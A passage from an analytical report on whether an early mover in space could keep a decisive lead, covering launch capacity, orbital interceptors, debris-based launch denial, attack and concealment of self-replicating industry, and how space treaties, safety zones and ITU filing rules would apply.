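Most of this advantage belongs to one company, whose interests may differ from Washington's. *Outsourcing the final frontier* (2026), a Cambridge paper on the politics of space companies, warns that such firms can exploit unclear laws and blur the line between public and private power. The basic ability to reach orbit is much more widespread. Fourteen organisations each launched more than one orbital rocket successfully in 2025, according to the investment firm a16z, and six of them were Chinese.

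### Ten years to copy a rocket

The reusable booster is a good test of how fast rivals copy a valuable machine in the launch industry. SpaceX first landed a Falcon 9 booster after an orbital launch in December 2015. Rivals could watch the landing on video, and the savings were clear within a few years. No Chinese company tried to land a booster from an orbital flight until December 2025, when LandSpace's Zhuque-3 reached orbit but lost its booster.

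China then recovered its first booster in July 2026, when a ship caught a Long March 10B stage in a net, and LandSpace landed a Zhuque-3 on legs in August. The July recovery came six months earlier than analysts had expected, according to finanzen.at's *SpaceX-Aktie unter Druck* (2026).

The whole interval is ten years and seven months. If an industry doubled every year, a head start that long would leave the leader with 99.9% of the total. But most of the delay passed before anyone in China flew such a rocket. LandSpace unveiled Zhuque-3 in 2023, so it needed about three years once it was committed. At the same doubling time, a three-year head start gives the leader only 89%. A rival that took self-replicating industry seriously from the beginning would probably act more like LandSpace after 2023 than like China in 2016.

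Secrecy explains little of the delay. The American company Blue Origin had a very rich owner and could draw on the same suppliers and engineers as SpaceX, yet it did not land an orbital booster until November 2025. Building and testing large hardware seems to have been the slow part. AI could speed up that work for both leaders and followers, although each would still need factories and test stands.

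It also takes years to get from recovering a booster to launching often. SpaceX took 15 months after its first recovery to fly a booster again, and Falcon 9 went from eight launches in 2016 to 165 in 2025, doubling about every two years. That growth depended on Starlink, the company's own satellite network, to fill the rockets. Starlink has around 11,100 working satellites, while China's rival network, Guowang, has a little over 200.

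A ten-year lead in reusable rockets has produced a fourfold advantage in cargo, far less than the exponential formula would give with annual doubling. Rockets don't build rockets, and the number of launches depends on how many satellites people will pay for. The lead is therefore decent evidence of how long a head start can last, but we can't infer much from it about how far ahead a self-replicating industry would get in that time.

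### Plans and hardware

Companies and governments have announced far more than they have built. In January 2026 SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million satellites that would serve as data centres, and in February Elon Musk, who runs the company, said its focus had shifted to a "self-growing city" on the Moon. China and Russia plan a joint lunar research station in the 2030s, powered by a nuclear reactor.

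Orbital computing is still at the stage of small experiments. The American company Starcloud launched a satellite carrying one of Nvidia's data-centre chips in November 2025. The business case for doing this at scale depends on near-constant sunlight and on Starship cutting launch costs towards $100 a kilogram, as Parrack and Davidson discuss in Forethought's *Will we put data centers in space*.

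SpaceX reported 1.7 gigawatts of installed computing capacity in September 2026, all of it on Earth. Even at an optimistic 100 watts per kilogram, satellites with the same capacity would weigh 17,000 tonnes and take SpaceX more than eight years to launch at its present rate. If it succeeded, SpaceX would own a large power industry in space, and the rockets to enlarge it, before anyone had built a self-replicating factory. But it would not have a seed for self-replicating industry, because the satellites could not manufacture anything.

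Nobody has built a power station, a refinery or a workshop on the Moon, so no country yet has installed equipment there that could serve as a measure of a head start.

### Interceptors that could stop a launch

An actor with most of the rockets might also use them to stop others from launching. Golden Dome, a missile-defence system that President Trump ordered in January 2025, is the nearest thing to a plan for the necessary weapons. It includes interceptors in orbit that would hit enemy missiles in the boost phase, the first few minutes of flight when the engines are burning. General Chance Saltzman, then head of the US Space Force, said he wanted the interceptors to work "as far from the homeland" as possible, according to TWZ's *Putting Missile Interceptors In Space Critical To Defending U.S. Citizens* (2025).

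The US Air Force began studying orbital interceptors in 1961, and Golden Dome's are more or less the Brilliant Pebbles of the Reagan era, according to FPRI's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026). Orbital interceptors are appealing because they could hit a missile before its engines stop, after which it can release decoys. Interceptors on land, at sea or in aircraft usually can't get close enough to do that. A physicists' conference talk, *The "Golden Dome": Space-Based Interceptors and Their Implications*, gives both reasons but calls the scheme technically challenging.

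The main difficulty is that satellites keep moving. An interceptor that is over the launch site now will be over an ocean in a quarter of an hour, so the owner needs enough interceptors to always have one within reach. A rough count of how many can start by assuming that an interceptor averages 4 kilometres a second and leaves one minute after a launch.

- A solid-fuelled missile burns for about three minutes. The interceptor has two minutes to reach it and can cover a circle with a radius of 480 kilometres. Covering the Earth with such circles takes about 700 interceptors.
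- A rocket bound for orbit burns for about eight and a half minutes. The interceptor has seven and a half and can cover a radius of 1,800 kilometres, so about 50 are enough.

The true numbers would be higher, because circles overlap and orbits bunch together near the poles, but the ratio of 14 to one should roughly hold. Stopping a space launch is much easier than stopping a missile, partly because the rocket is larger and leaves from a known pad. Two MIT researchers argue in Defense One's *Space-based interceptors make even less sense now* (2026) that decoys would defeat interceptors that attack missiles after the boost phase. Decoys would be of little help to a cargo ship on its way to the Moon, because it may have to wait in orbit for days while tankers refuel it, which gives an attacker plenty of time to tell it from the decoys.

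Both counts are for one launch at a time. If a rival launches 20 rockets together from the same coast, the defender needs 20 interceptors within reach, and its constellation has to grow from 50 to 1,000. SpaceX could launch that many in six months if each weighed a tonne. A commenter on *Could space debris block access to outer space*, a post by Moorhouse, suggests adding lasers in orbit, because weapons there fire down at fragile rockets, while weapons on the ground have to climb out of Earth's gravity or shine through the atmosphere. The commenter concedes that the defender has to spread its satellites around the world while the rival can concentrate everything in one place.

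### Countermeasures and nuclear weapons

Rivals could fight back with jamming, hacking, ground-based lasers or strikes on launch sites, all of which Parrack and Davidson discuss. Jamming and hacking attack the links between satellites and their operators, and a ground-based laser can blind a sensor without destroying anything. Missiles are cruder but widely available. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits*, a missile with a range of 2,000 kilometres can typically lift the same payload about 1,000 kilometres straight up, and hitting a satellite can be easier than hitting another missile.

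A rival can get past the constellation without destroying all of it, by choosing when to launch, knocking out the few interceptors that will be overhead then, and sending its rockets through the gap. Other interceptors then drift into the gap, so the rival would have to repeat this for every shipment, and the side with more rockets can replace its losses faster. A leader with 99% of launch capacity would probably win the orbital part of this war of attrition.

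Parrack expects the United States to build satellites that can shoot down rivals' rockets, but to hold back from using them. It is plausible that the United States will build them, because missile defence gives it a reason to do so regardless of its plans for the Moon. Using them to shut rivals out would mean shooting down a nuclear power's rockets in peacetime.

It is disputed whether working interceptors would remove the danger of nuclear retaliation. An article in War on the Rocks argues that they could stop much of a missile salvo, which would upend a basis of nuclear stability that has lasted since the 1960s, though possibly at a cost of trillions of dollars. *Golden Dome for America and its Impact on Nuclear Strategic Stability* (Ayala Arboleda and Sooi, 2026) calls the project highly ambitious.

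The rough count above suggests that the leader could block rivals' launches long before it could protect itself from nuclear attack. A thousand interceptors could stop 20 rockets launched together, but only one or two missiles. Stopping a hundred missiles from one region would take about 70,000 interceptors, and even those could not stop cruise missiles and other weapons that stay inside the atmosphere. If a country used its interceptors to keep rivals out of space, those rivals could still strike its cities. This seems the best reason to expect restraint, which would also be consistent with how the United States acted from 1945 to 1949, when it alone had atomic bombs and never used that monopoly to stop the Soviet Union from building its own.

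This restraint could still weaken. The Hoover Institution has published an argument that escorting each satellite is impractical, so the only practical way to defend satellites against direct attack is to control who reaches orbit. A government that accepted this argument might inspect or block launches to protect its own satellites, even if it had no interest in settling the solar system. Project Ploughshares' *Freedom in outer space at risk* warns that access to space may become restricted in this way.

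### Closing space with debris

A cruder way to shut rivals out is to fill the space around Earth with debris. Moorhouse examines this method in Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025), which he describes as a rough research note. A first mover could launch its own seed, scatter debris behind it and gain years without competition.

The expected number of lethal hits on a rocket that passes through is

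E = nσvT

Here *n* is the number of dangerous fragments per cubic metre, *σ* is the rocket's cross-sectional area, *v* is the fragments' speed relative to the rocket and *T* is the time the rocket spends among them. The chance of getting through is e^(−E). A rocket with an area of 100 square metres crosses the crowded region in about 500 seconds, so at today's debris levels we would expect roughly one lethal hit in two million launches. Satellites run a far greater risk because they stay there for years.

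Moorhouse considers Kessler syndrome, a chain reaction in which collisions produce fragments that cause more collisions. In a very pessimistic version, space becomes 500,000 times more dangerous than it is today. Deliberately dispersing debris could be worse, because the attacker could choose the deadliest particle size, about a millimetre.

| Debris | Expected hits per launch | Launches that get through |
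|---|---|---|
| Today's | 0.0000005 | Nearly all |
| Severe Kessler syndrome | 0.25 | 78% |
| 6,000 tonnes of deliberate debris | 1 | 36% |
| 59,000 tonnes | 10 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 590,000 tonnes | 100 | 1 in 10⁴³ |

The last three rows use the formula Moorhouse gives for deliberate debris, which yields 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ hits per kilogram. His text puts the tonnages for 10 and 100 hits at about 6,000 and 60,000, which is ten times too low, apparently because he made a mistake converting kilograms to tonnes. He estimates that about 40 Starship launches could carry enough debris to make leaving Earth vastly expensive, but the formula implies nearly 400. At the present rate, the whole world would need about 20 years to launch that much debris.

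These are also worst cases, because they assume that every fragment destroys what it hits. A thin outer sheet, like those on the International Space Station, can protect a spacecraft by shattering a fragment before it reaches the wall behind. Moorhouse thinks the attacker would probably need 10 to 1,000 times more debris than in his worst case.

Using debris to block rivals would also be politically difficult. Hundreds of launches carrying sand or metal shot would be hard to explain to other countries, which could bomb the launch sites or launch their own seed factories before the debris became too thick. The debris would also destroy the attacker's own satellites and cut its factory off from Earth, and the factory could not keep growing if it still imported its processors.

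Debris would be easier to launch from the Moon, where gravity is much weaker, but rock thrown towards Earth swings past and out again unless something slows it down. Braking in the atmosphere would take three to six months, giving others time to respond, and most of the loose sand would never settle into the right orbit. Moorhouse concludes that debris is mainly a threat to satellites and that better ways to block launches may exist. The interceptor figures support this, since a thousand tonnes of interceptors could do more to stop launches than 6,000 tonnes of metal shot, and would leave their owner free to come and go.

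### Attack and defence as industry grows

An attack on an industry that keeps doubling delays its growth. If a rival destroys half of the industry, the owner needs one doubling to recover. Recovery takes 3.3 doublings after a 90% loss and 6.6 after a 99% loss. To cancel a lead that would have given the leader a 99% share, an attacker therefore has to destroy about 99% of what the leader has built.

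While the leader has only one seed on the Moon, a rival could easily destroy it. In 2009 NASA deliberately crashed a spent rocket stage of about two tonnes into a crater near the lunar south pole. It hit at 2.5 kilometres a second, with the energy of one and a half tonnes of TNT. A 100-tonne factory under a thin roof of solar cells would not survive a direct hit, and the attacker would not have to land anything gently or build anything there. The owner might have a few days' warning. It could land a second seed elsewhere, but the rival could send another impactor costing far less. The attacker has a large advantage at this stage, and only fear of the consequences on Earth protects the seed.

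An industry spread over many bodies is much harder to set back because an attacker has to hit so many targets. Hitting each one is feasible, since NASA's DART probe hit an asteroid about 160 metres across in 2022, when it was 11 million kilometres from Earth. To destroy 99% of an industry divided equally among a thousand sites, the attacker would have to hit 990 of them. If its weapons take two years to arrive and the number of sites doubles every year, a salvo large enough to hit every site at launch would cover only a quarter of the sites on arrival. The leader could also see the weapons coming and would have the larger industry for building defences.

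This protection is limited by how widely production of the hardest-to-make parts is spread. If a thousand mines and workshops all depended on one chip factory, a rival would only need to hit that factory.

A partial Dyson swarm changes the balance again because it provides enough energy to attack at great distances. In *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, Stone suggests that a leader could use lasers or missiles to destroy a rival's swarm, though he says it is unclear how. The physics of lasers at least permits such an attack. A perfectly focused infrared beam from an array a kilometre wide would spread to a spot about 370 metres across over the Earth–Sun distance. At a trillion watts, the light in that spot would be about 7,000 times as intense as sunlight on Earth. Even 0.1% of a swarm would produce about a hundred billion times that power, and the beam would arrive without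 warning.

But a laggard with a hundredth of the leader's swarm would still have a billion times the power it needed to do the same. The leader would have to destroy nearly everything in its first attack or expect retaliation within minutes. Collectors are cheap and easy to replace, but factories and the cities on Earth are not. Attack probably has the advantage here too, but the advantage goes to whoever fires first, who may not be the actor who started building first. A rival could anticipate this and decide to act while the leader was still small.

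### Hiding a swarm

Early construction would be safer if nobody noticed it. Stone suggests that a first mover could pose as an asteroid-mining company for years. It could turn its thin collectors edge-on to the Earth, or work on the far side of the Sun. He is about 20% sure that anyone could do this, and says it would not last long.

A solar collector in the asteroid belt can't hide from Earth by turning edge-on. It has to face the Sun to work, and from the middle of the belt Earth never appears more than about 22 degrees from the Sun, so a working collector always presents at least 93% of its area to Earth. Nearly all the sunlight it absorbs ends up as heat, so it also glows in the infrared, and astronomers already find asteroids by that glow. One square kilometre of collectors might pass for a small asteroid, but after ten doublings the collectors would have the area of a disc 36 kilometres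 across, and astronomers would notice a new object that size.

The far side of the Sun is a better hiding place, but only temporarily. An asteroid 5% farther from the Sun than the Earth orbits more slowly, so the Earth gradually catches up with it. The asteroid would appear within 20 degrees of the Sun for about three years at a time, and telescopes on the ground see poorly that close to the Sun. NASA's twin STEREO probes watched the far side of the Sun in 2011, and any worried government could send similar probes.

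Hiding the machines' purpose seems easier than hiding the machines. A mining company has a legitimate reason to launch robots, furnaces and solar panels, and a few doublings of each would look like a successful business. If the owner hid its purpose for three years while its industry doubled every eight months, it would be 4.5 doublings ahead and have about 96% of the total. One of Stone's commenters gives a good reason to doubt that this would go unnoticed for so long. Most of the technology does not exist yet, and developing it would take a joint research effort larger than Apollo, which is "the opposite of discreet".

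### Shading a rival

Stone also points out that an actor could take a rival's sunlight by building collectors closer to the Sun. He expects actors to race inward until the heat becomes too great.

Blocking sunlight from a chosen rival would be difficult. Because the Sun is so wide, a panel one kilometre across, at a fifth of the Earth's distance from the Sun, casts a full shadow only about 21 kilometres long. Beyond that, it dims the light only slightly. The panel also orbits faster than anything farther from the Sun, so it would soon move out of line with its target. To halve a rival's sunlight, an actor would have to cover about half of the sky as seen from the Sun, which would already give it half of the Sun's output. Unless it left a gap for the Earth, it would also dim the sunlight there, giving the whole world a grievance.

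Stone's point does hold for a whole swarm, though, and it weakens the case for the first mover. Enclosing the Sun at a quarter of Mercury's distance takes one-sixteenth of the area, or four fewer doublings. If the leader built its swarm near Mercury's orbit, a rival four doublings behind could still build inside it and take the light first. Heat makes this difficult but not impossible. A black panel that close would reach about 1,060 kelvin, far too hot for ordinary solar cells, while a mirror that reflected 90% of the light would stay near 600 kelvin. The advantage would go to whoever had the most heat-resistant collectors. A leader could protect itself by building close to the Sun from the start, or by using its larger industry to stop rivals from building inside its swarm.

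### What stays on Earth

All of the leader's early strength in space depends on a few places on the ground. The 24 American launches of September and October 2026 left from four sites: 13 from Vandenberg in California, five from Cape Canaveral, five from Mahia in New Zealand and one from Starbase in Texas. Starship has reached orbit only from Starbase. China made 15 launches, 13 from three sites on land and two from platforms at sea, which are harder to target. A rival that could not win a fight in orbit could attack the launch pads, rocket factories or supply ports, at some risk of a general war.

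American military writers already treat conflict in space and conflict on Earth as connected. The special edition of *Æther* (2023), a journal of the US Air Force's university, has an article on orbital weapons against satellites and another on responding to aggression in space with action on Earth.

If the leader's space industry reached full closure, making everything it needs, it could no longer need launch pads, and once it had spread to many bodies a rival could do little to damage it. But its owners, their families and their government would still be on Earth. A rival with no hope of competing in space could still threaten them with missiles and demand a share of the solar system in return for not attacking. To defeat that threat, the leader would need near-perfect missile defence, a way to disarm its rivals first, or machines that would keep working whatever happened to their owners.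 A larger space industry would not automatically provide any of these, and few governments would want machines of that kind.

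## What treaties, laws and state practice let an early mover keep

As long as a leader's owners and government live on Earth, law is useful to them because they do not have to deter a rival that accepts their claims. The main text is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which the United Nations (2002) published in one volume with four later agreements. It has 118 parties, including the United States, China and Russia, according to the encyclopedia article *Outer Space Treaty*. Diplomats finished it two and a half years before anyone walked on the Moon, and they worried more about territorial claims and nuclear weapons than about mining.

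### What the Outer Space Treaty gives each side

Articles I and II of the Outer Space Treaty favour later arrivals. Article I lets every state explore and use celestial bodies on an equal basis, with free access to all areas of them. Article II prohibits national appropriation "by means of use or occupation, or by any other means". A state that has mined a crater for 30 years therefore has no better title to it than it had on landing, and a rival may start operations nearby.

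Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty helps the leader by preserving ownership of objects in space, including those "landed or constructed on a celestial body", and of their parts. A rival may land beside a factory but may not take its machines, so an actor that wants secure property does better to turn rock into machinery than to fence it off. However, the article gives a state jurisdiction over launched objects on its registry, which fits self-replicating industry badly because factories built from lunar soil by other factories are never launched. After ten doublings, such factories would make up 99.9% of the industry.

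The Outer Space Treaty's ban on national appropriation doesn't mention companies, but Article VI largely closes that loophole by making states responsible for what their companies do in space and requiring states to authorise and continually supervise it. A government can hardly authorise a company to take what the government itself is forbidden to take. But companies can choose where to register, and a small country with one very rich space company might not supervise it closely.

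Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty requires states to act with "due regard" to each other's interests. A state that has reason to expect its plans to cause harmful interference must consult the others first, and a state that fears interference may ask for talks. Neither duty requires anyone's consent, and the treaty sets no deadline for the talks and provides no judge to settle the dispute. If the talks last two years and the leader keeps building, an industry that doubles annually will be four times as large by the time they end.

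Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty lets states visit each other's stations on celestial bodies, provided they open their own in return. Visitors must give reasonable notice and avoid disrupting normal operations. This is a weak right of inspection, but it would at least let a laggard count the leader's factories. Article IV bans military bases on celestial bodies. It also bans weapons of mass destruction in orbit, but not conventional weapons. A leader therefore could not lawfully fortify its mine on the Moon, but it could put interceptors in orbit above the mine.

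Any party can leave the Outer Space Treaty by giving one year's notice under Article XVI. During that year, an industry would double once if its doubling time were a year, or 17 times at the fastest published estimate of three weeks. Leaving might not free the leader to claim territory, because many lawyers regard the ban on national appropriation as customary international law, which also binds states outside the treaty. Giving notice would also warn rivals a year ahead, at the stage when the leader's industry is easiest to attack. The leader would probably do better to stay in the treaty and argue for an interpretation that favors it.

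### Owning the ore but not the ground

An early mover benefits most from reading Article II of the Outer Space Treaty as covering territory but not the material extracted from it. Supporters of this reading compare space mining with fishing on the high seas, where nobody owns the ocean but a crew owns its catch. They also note that Article I expressly allows "use", and that no one protested when the United States kept 382 kilograms of Moon rock from the Apollo landings. Opponents reply that Article II lists "use" among the forbidden means of appropriation, and that keeping samples for science is a poor precedent for selling ore. The fishing comparison also has a weakness, because fish stocks can replenish themselves, unlike mineral deposits.

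The Moon Agreement of 1979 makes the Moon and its natural resources "the common heritage of mankind" and applies the same rules to the other bodies of the solar system. It bars any state, company or person from owning the surface, the subsurface or "natural resources in place". A miner could still argue that it owns what it has removed, because those resources are no longer "in place". When mining is about to become feasible, the parties must set up an international regime to govern it and share the benefits equitably, with special consideration for developing countries and for countries that contributed to exploration.

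According to *Corporations controlling territory in space*, only 18 countries had joined the Moon Agreement by about 2020, and the United States, Russia and China were not among them. Saudi Arabia has since left, after giving the required one year's notice. The agreement has the strictest rule on space resources, but it binds almost no one who could soon break that rule.

Four countries have passed laws that favour miners. A 2015 US law entitles American citizens to possess, use and sell any space resource they obtain, subject to US international obligations, and disclaims sovereignty over any celestial body. Luxembourg's 2017 law declares that people can own space resources and requires companies to get permission for their missions. The United Arab Emirates passed its law in 2019. Japan's 2021 law gives a company ownership of what it extracts under a government-approved plan.

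These laws give a miner a legal title to show lenders, and a US or Japanese court would presumably enforce that title against a thief within its jurisdiction. They cannot oblige China or Russia to respect the title, and Russia has criticised the laws. The United States has also tried to set a precedent for private ownership and sale of lunar material. In 2020 NASA signed contracts to buy small amounts of lunar soil from four companies, in one case for a dollar.

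The same position appears in NASA's *The Artemis Accords* (2020), a set of principles for civil space agencies. Signatories affirm that extraction "does not inherently constitute national appropriation". Eight countries signed at first, and 70 had signed by July 2026, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Serbia, Mauritius Bring Artemis Accords to 70* (2026). The Accords are a political commitment and do not cover military activities or companies acting on their own. If the 70 governments act consistently on their shared reading, it will influence how the Outer Space Treaty is interpreted, but it cannot by itself settle the treaty's meaning because China and Russia have not signed the Accords.

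A UN working group is looking for wording on space resources that everyone could accept, but governments have agreed on very little that would decide how much an early mover could keep. *Updated draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities* (Freeland and Ahmed, 2025) separates the points on which governments broadly agree from those on which they do not. The agreed points mostly restate the Outer Space Treaty. The disputed points include the clause that extraction is not inherently appropriation, a right to declare temporary safety zones, and a duty to avoid destroying a celestial body. The registration of machines built in space appears only on a list of possible later topics.

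The extraction clause still lacked agreement in October 2025, according to Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025). The chair of the UN working group promised a consolidated draft by early September and hoped for consensus by 2027, according to the United Nations' *Outer Space*, an automatic transcript of an April 2026 session. The principles would then go to the UN's space committee, which must agree by consensus, and perhaps to the General Assembly, according to *Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities*, from the UN's space office, UNOOSA. Even if adopted, they would be a recommendation.

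### Safety zones

The Accords also let a signatory announce a safety zone, the area in which its operations, or an accident, could reasonably cause harmful interference. Other signatories then notify and coordinate with it before operating there. The zone has to be reasonable in size, change with the operation and end when the operation ends. Signatories also promise to respect free access to all areas of celestial bodies.

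Such zones make physical sense because a lander's exhaust can damage nearby equipment. When Apollo 12 landed about 160 metres from an old probe in 1969, its exhaust sandblasted the probe. NASA has since recommended that landers stay two kilometres away from the Apollo sites.

Zones around self-replicating factories, however, could cover ground much faster than mining could use it up. If every 100-tonne factory gets a circular zone with a radius of two kilometres, or about 12.6 square kilometres, 3 million factories would cover the Moon's surface of 38 million square kilometres. A single seed factory would reach that number after about 22 doublings, whereas consuming the whole Moon would take 59.

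A head start is harder to overcome when there is less time to catch up. By the catch-up formula from the growth models, a latecomer seven years behind an industry that doubles annually needs a doubling time about 12% shorter to catch up before the Moon's material runs out, and about a third shorter to catch up before the zones cover the Moon. The rule that zones are temporary would not help the latecomer, because a factory that operates continuously keeps its zone.

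Zones that large would be incompatible with free access, and rivals would call them unreasonable long before the zones met. The Accords provide no judge to decide who is right. They require only notice and coordination, not permission, so a rival that gave notice and landed without permission would have a good legal argument. How well a zone keeps rivals out therefore depends mainly on whether other countries choose to treat it as a boundary.

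### The sunlit peaks

On a few ridges near the lunar poles, an early mover could keep others out without declaring a zone at all. Elvis, Milligan and Krolikowski (2016), in *The Peaks of Eternal Light*, show how. The Moon's axis tilts by only about 1.5 degrees, so at the poles the Sun circles close to the horizon and some high ground is almost always in sunlight. All the ground of this kind adds up to about one square kilometre, or one part in 38 million of the surface. (The paper's own fraction, a hundredth of a billionth, comes to only about 380 square metres, which is the size of one patch near the south pole.)

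The southern patches that are sunlit more than 70% of the time cover a few hundred square metres each, but ten metres above the ground, an area of 200 by 500 metres is sunlit more than 90% of the time.

Elvis and colleagues imagine a country that lays a wire 100 metres long on posts along one of these ridges. The wire is a radio telescope for studying the Sun at wavelengths longer than ten metres, which the Earth's atmosphere blocks, and it needs an unbroken view. It would be cheap and scientifically respectable. But if a vehicle came near, its electrical noise would swamp the signal, and it might knock over the posts. The country could therefore keep others away without claiming the ridge, by reminding visitors of their duty under Article XII not to interfere with normal operations. They argue that this would give the country "everything that matters in terms of appropriation and effective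 control".

The operator of a power station could make the same argument. At the lunar pole the Sun never rises more than 1.5 degrees above the horizon, so a panel ten metres tall casts a shadow at least 380 metres long. The first operator on a ridge could object that almost any tower nearby would shade the existing panels for part of each month.

Other countries could object. Article XII regulates visits to a facility, which does not obviously include landing on the other end of the same ridge, and Article I guarantees access to all areas. They could also dispute that the telescope was really for science. Elvis and colleagues cite the International Court of Justice's 2014 ruling that Japan's Antarctic whaling was not for scientific purposes, which suggests that judges can recognise a pretext. But Japan left the whaling convention in 2019 and resumed commercial hunting. Elvis and colleagues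 would prefer time-limited licences for the peaks. They also warn that whoever occupies the peaks may not be first to the asteroids, where a rival could use the same precedent against them.

The ridge could supply a useful but small amount of power. A row of panels ten metres high along its full 500 metres would generate about 2 megawatts when it faced the Sun, assuming 30% efficiency. That is just enough for NASA's 1980 seed factory, which needs 1.7 megawatts, so a second factory would need another source. A rival that brought a nuclear reactor would lose nothing by being shut out of the ridge. If it instead had to spend two years building one, and industry doubled annually, the leader would gain two doublings and have 80% of their combined capacity.

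### Frequencies and orbits

First-come rights in space already exist for radio. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, keeps a register of the frequencies and orbits that satellites use. A government files the technical details on behalf of an operator, and in most frequency bands the filing date sets the operator's place in the queue. Later filers must coordinate with earlier ones and avoid interfering with them.

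The ITU sets deadlines to discourage governments from reserving frequencies they will never use. Since 2019, the main deadlines for large constellations have been as follows.

| Years after filing | Satellites required | Penalty for missing the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | One, working for 90 days | The filing lapses |
| 9 | 10% of the constellation | A cut to ten times the number in orbit |
| 12 | 50% | A cut to twice the number in orbit |
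| 14 | 100% | A cut to the number in orbit |

Because filing costs very little compared with launching, governments file for satellites in large numbers. Between 2017 and 2022 they filed for more than a million, including over 300,000 on behalf of Rwanda. In December 2025 China filed for about 200,000 more, roughly a thousand times as many as its Guowang constellation has in orbit. When SpaceX applied for its million satellites, it also asked for a waiver of the American deployment deadlines. Most of these satellites will probably never fly, but a place in the queue can still strengthen its holder's position in later negotiations.

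A self-replicating industry could easily meet these deadlines, so a use-it-or-lose-it rule would favour fast-growing actors over slow-growing ones. Going from 10% of a constellation in year nine to all of it in year 14 takes 3.3 doublings in five years, or one every 18 months. An actor whose industry doubled every year could file for an enormous constellation, do little for most of a decade and still finish on time.

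ITU priority is weaker than ownership. It protects radio links but does not stop another operator from flying satellites at the same altitude, although crowding may. The ITU's rules also end at 3,000 gigahertz, far below the frequency of visible light, so they do not cover lasers.

The ITU's frequency register works without enforcement largely because interference usually harms both sides. Two operators that transmit on the same frequency over the same area may both lose their signal, so each has a reason to respect the register. Ice and metal are different, because an operator that ignores a claim and takes the material ends up with more of it. The ITU's success is therefore weak evidence that first-come claims to an asteroid would hold.

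In the Bogota Declaration of 1976, Colombia, Ecuador, Indonesia, Kenya and several other equatorial countries claimed the stretches of geostationary orbit above their territory. A satellite in this orbit, about 35,800 kilometres above the equator, stays over the same spot on the ground. The countries argued that the orbit is a natural resource of the countries below it because it depends on the Earth's gravity. They also argued that the Outer Space Treaty never defines where outer space begins.

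Other governments rejected the claim, and satellite operators kept using the orbit without asking permission. The equatorial states had no rockets to occupy it themselves and no way to make anyone pay. Their campaign still had some effect. The ITU's constitution now calls for equitable access and mentions the geographical situation of particular countries, and in certain frequency bands every country has reserved capacity, no matter when it launches. Countries that could not launch anything won this reserved capacity because the ITU needed their cooperation.

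### One asteroid, a whole asteroid and the Sun

Mining part of an asteroid is probably lawful. NASA's OSIRIS-REx probe brought back about 120 grams of the asteroid Bennu in 2023, and nobody disputed who owned them. A company that took 7,300 of Bennu's roughly 73 million tonnes would leave 99.99% of the asteroid, and others could still land there. The company would own what it took under the four national laws and under the 70 signatories' reading of the treaty. Opponents would have to show that taking kilotonnes is legally different from taking grams.

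Consuming all of Bennu is much harder to defend. If a miner owns each tonne it extracts, it can extract every tonne and end up owning an entire celestial body, which Article II forbids. It would also leave no areas for others to access freely. A miner could reply that the treaty never defines "celestial body" and that a rock small enough to process is only a loose object. Freeland and Ahmed's draft shows how unprepared the law is for this. Its clause against destroying a celestial body lacks agreement, while the broadly agreed part asks miners to restore the areas they affect to their original condition as far as practicable.

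The objection would also come late. A 100-tonne seed that doubled in mass every year would use 9% of the asteroid Bennu in 16 years and the rest in another three and a half. If a government waited for clear evidence of appropriation before asking for consultations, the asteroid could be used up before the consultations ended.

Jordan Stone writes that seizing power with a Dyson swarm is "completely legal" today because every step has a precedent. Probes have collected asteroid material, and NASA's Parker Solar Probe already gathers sunlight in orbit around the Sun. He is right that no rule mentions solar collectors. According to *The Artemis Accords and International Space Law*, the Accords apply to orbits around the Moon and Mars but not to other orbits in the solar system. The right to visit stations covers only those on celestial bodies. The UN draft's definition of space resources would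 exclude solar energy, but only in bracketed words that governments have not yet accepted. Elvis (2023) reminded the UN's space committee that "Not all resources are material", citing the peaks, and the point applies even more to a swarm.

The precedents are for very small uses, however. The Parker Solar Probe's panels produce a few hundred watts, about a trillion trillionth of the Sun's output. Article II of the Outer Space Treaty bars national appropriation of outer space as well as celestial bodies, and a country that surrounded the Sun with collectors would clearly be excluding everyone else by use and occupation. This would also be hard to reconcile with equal freedom of use, or with due regard for other countries, which depend on sunlight.

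The strength of those objections depends on the size of the swarm. If collectors spread evenly around the Sun blocked 0.1% of its light, sunlight at the Earth would dim by about as much as it does over the 11-year sunspot cycle, and few governments would call that harmful interference. If they blocked 1%, the planet would eventually cool by one to two degrees, which governments would certainly call harmful. Growing from the first size to the second would take 3.3 doublings, or a little over two years at Armstrong and Sandberg's pace. A leader could avoid the harm by leaving a gap in the swarm for sunlight to reach the Earth, but it would still be taking the rest of the light.

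Stone's statement is therefore right for a small swarm but doubtful for one large enough to give a decisive advantage. A lawyer could make a serious case against the larger swarm under Articles I, II and IX, and might well win if a court existed to hear it. By the time that case was strong, the leader would already have tens of billions of times as much energy as humanity uses today.

### Law without a court

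The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute between states only if both have accepted its jurisdiction, and the Outer Space Treaty does not require them to. States have occasionally paid for damage under space law without a court ruling. In 1978 Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor on board, scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada. Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars, and in 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay 3 million. That was a small sum to pay for good relations, and a similar negotiation seems unlikely to make an early mover give up an asteroid.

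Law can also help a leader justify what it takes. An extraction rule that 70 governments have endorsed gives allies a reason to recognise the leader's property and trade in it, and makes a rival's seizure of it look like theft. The leader gets these benefits only if it has followed the rule, so it has some reason to accept limits. Those limits will be looser if the leader helps to write them. An actor that expects to be first should therefore want the law to settle early on ownership of extracted material and generous safety zones, while one that expects to be late should want free access and shared benefits.

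Agreed rules can prevent fights that nobody wants. Two mining companies that both want to avoid a collision need some way to decide who moves, and a dated public notice may be enough. This works best when there is plenty of room, as there will be early on except on the peaks and in the best orbits.

A government that regards a claim as unlawful can penalize the claimant on Earth by freezing its assets, banning its products or refusing it a licence to operate. SpaceX needs permission from each country where it sells Starlink service, which lets many governments put pressure on the company that launches most of the world's cargo into space. Such penalties hurt most while the industry in space still needs customers and parts from Earth. If that industry reached full closure, meaning it could make everything it needed, the penalties would affect only its owners.

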